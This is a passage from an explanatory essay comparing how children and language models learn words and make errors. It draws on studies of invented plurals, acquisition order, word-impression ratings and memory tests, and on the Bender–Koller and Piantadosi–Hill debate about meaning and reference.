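Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, show how much input can matter even when a model's performance looks humanlike. They asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. An English speaker who has never seen the word "sottle" knows that its plural is "sottles". The models did about as well as people overall, but they did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek.

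The researchers had no figures for the amount of training text, so they used the number of speakers as a substitute. English and Spanish have many more speakers and so probably supply more training text, but they also have simpler grammar on the researchers' measure, which makes the comparison less clear than the title suggests. The best evidence comes from Spanish and Catalan, which are almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42, yet the models did better in Spanish.

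The test itself can also make children's and models' errors look alike, as in the Dutch analogies, where any wrong answer would have looked like association. A forced choice between two pictures or two definitions can do the same, because it allows only one wrong answer.

Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were and how unpredictable the text was for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The models' answers still helped to predict people's answers, which makes a simple frequency effect less likely. These controls can't exclude subtler effects of input, such as the information in text about how people cook stew.

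Learners with similar input may come to organise it in similar ways, so learners whose errors have a common cause may also share a representation. But if the input would have produced the error however they organised it, the error isn't evidence that they do. The experiments with damaged copies of LLaVA showed that different causes can lead to nearly the same errors even inside a single network.

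A researcher can test a suspected common cause by changing it. Suppose a model chooses the more frequent sense of an invented word. If a copy trained with the frequencies reversed chooses the other sense, the preference came from the input. Two groups of children could learn the same word from stories, one group with the original frequencies and the other with the reversed ones. If both groups and both copies of the model favored the sense they had met more often, their shared preference would show only that they can all track frequency. An error that persisted in both children and models after the reversal would be much more interesting, because frequency couldn't explain it.

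### Different errors and hidden competence

Different errors are in one respect easier to interpret than shared ones, because if a model and a child respond differently to the same evidence under fair conditions, they probably process it differently. This doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, since a different kind of learner might understand the word in a different way.

In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the answers right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people. These models also resembled people less, largely because they avoided common human mistakes. At least some humanlike errors, such as forgetting where north is, seem unnecessary for understanding. If they were necessary, a model would lose some of its understanding every time it stopped making one, which seems absurd.

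Some failures may also be slips that hide what a learner knows. Studdiford and Lupyan mention earlier research in which people could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones, but often mistook 798 for an odd number. Some who classified it correctly still thought that 798 was "less even" than 400. Few of us would say that these people don't know what "even" means. We might judge a model the same way when it defines a word correctly and then misapplies it.

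An error deserves more patience if whoever made it can then correct it. Someone who called 798 odd will usually correct the mistake when asked to look at the last digit. A model that answers correctly when the question is clearer, or when it has more time to reason, probably made a slip too.

If there are different kinds of understanding, a model's successes are also harder to interpret. By the keystone argument, a model can pass a test made for people and still misunderstand the concept.

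### Which words are easy to learn

Comparing when learners acquire words can reveal differences that a test given after learning would miss. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked how several models, including BERT and GPT-2, learned more than 600 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary during training. They then examined what predicted how early a model learned each word and compared the results with research on children.

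Frequency mattered far more for the models than for children. Concreteness (how closely a word is tied to things one can see or touch), word length and part of speech also affected children and the models very differently. Both were slower to learn words that tended to occur in long sentences. Early in training, the models mostly predicted common words. They then began to use the previous word, and only later made subtler predictions.

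*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) reports that concreteness alone explained about 26% of the variation in when children learn words, while frequency alone explained less than 1%. But adding frequency to an analysis that already included word length, sentence length, concreteness and part of speech raised the explained share from 36% to 42%, with more frequent words learned earlier. Words like "the" and "of" probably hide frequency's effect in the simpler analysis, because they are extremely common but children learn to say them late.

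These results count against the idea that children and these models learn words in the same way. Chang and Bergen take them as evidence that interaction and physical experience are important in childhood. That reading is reasonable, but adults may also name concrete things more clearly and at more helpful moments, as when a parent holds up a ball and says "ball". The results are weaker evidence about what children and models eventually learn. Two children may learn "spoon" and "more" in opposite orders and still come to know both words equally well.

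### Similar ratings and different memories

Another approach is to compare what people and models associate with a word. The University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) describes a study in *Behavior Research Methods* of 695 English words that children learn early. Researchers asked language models to rate how concrete and how social the words are, among other qualities, and compared the answers with people's ratings from earlier studies.

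The models agreed closely with people about some qualities, including concreteness, where the rank correlation was above 0.82. The University of Osaka's *AIが「ことばの印象」をどこまで再現できるかを検証*, a longer release in Japanese, adds that they differed widely on others, including iconicity (how much a word sounds like what it means) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the emotions). The correlations for these two were below 0.48. Agreement was also worse for words like "the" than for nouns and verbs.

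Models that learn "ball" late compared with children can still give it a concreteness rating similar to people's. The rating shows that a model has information that balls can be touched, but not where that information came from or whether the model uses it when interpreting a sentence. Some of the published human ratings may even have been in the models' training data.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models matching people's scores while making different mistakes. The researchers gave 50 people and nine models ten memory tests. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, whereas every model managed 20. The researchers then tried to make the models forget like people, either by stating in the prompt that human memory is limited or by letting the models keep only four short notes.

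Both methods brought the models' scores closer to people's on the digit test, but when the models failed on the same trials as people, they often failed differently:

| Measure | People | Models told to imitate limited memory | Models limited to four notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that had the right number of digits | 55% | 87% | not given; often too short |
| Chance of a wrong digit straight after another wrong digit | 71% | 56% | 94% |

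The models imitating people often repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people rarely do. The models with notes tended to leave off the end. The learners partly matched in which items they failed (the third level of comparison), but not in the kind of wrong answer they gave (the second). Failing the same items is weak evidence of a shared representation here, because long lists are harder for any learner with a limited memory.

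The study concerns digits, and its models forgot only because the researchers made them forget, but the same thing could happen with words. A developer could train a model to score like a four-year-old on stories about bands, and the model might still choose the wrong band for different reasons than any four-year-old would. Tracing the error inside the model, as Oh and colleagues did with "kick the bucket", could explain why the model makes it, but not why a child does.

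### Does a word need its object?

Many arguments about models and meaning stem from a disagreement about reference, the connection between a word and the things it names. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not what the speakers had in mind.

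"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies without seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

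A current chatbot could give sensible advice about the bear, because its training text contains a lot about bears and weapons. That makes the octopus a poor prediction of what models can do, but it doesn't refute the argument about meaning. Bender and Koller also hold that when the octopus's replies make sense, the reader has supplied the meaning.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, a state in someone's mind would mean "uncle" because of its connections to the states for "parent" and "brother", which a person can have without ever meeting an uncle. On their view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to decide whether it has meanings, and knowing that it was trained on text isn't enough.

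This reply is stronger for abstract words like "justice", since there is nothing to point at. For words like "squirrel", Bender and Koller have the stronger case, because someone who knew every fact about squirrels but couldn't recognise one would be missing something that most toddlers eventually acquire. Many current models also learn from images, so the original argument no longer applies to them in the same way, although a photograph of a squirrel still provides more limited contact than a squirrel in the garden.

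Word-sense errors can be direct evidence about conceptual role. If a model treated the two senses of "chicken" as no more closely related than the two senses of "bat", or treated a parent's brother as not necessarily an uncle, it would have some of the connections between concepts wrong. The experiments on related senses, invented containers and analogies all test such connections.

Word-sense errors can't settle whether meaning requires reference. A text-only model could use "dog" correctly in every sentence and still fail Bender and Koller's requirement. A toddler who points at a squirrel and says "dog" uses the word wrongly but is plainly talking about something in the world. Someone who thinks that the toddler has meaning and the model doesn't won't change their mind because of a score on a word-sense test.

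Errors can test the more modest claim that contact with things helps a learner get words right. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same text and give one of them pictures as well. If the pictures mainly reduced errors with words like "squirrel" and made little difference to "justice", that would be good evidence that seeing things helps a learner get their names right. The studies of mutual exclusivity described earlier didn't make this comparison. Even with such a result, Piantadosi and Hill could say that the pictures had improved the model's conceptual connections, while Bender and Koller could say that they had given some of its words a meaning for the first time.
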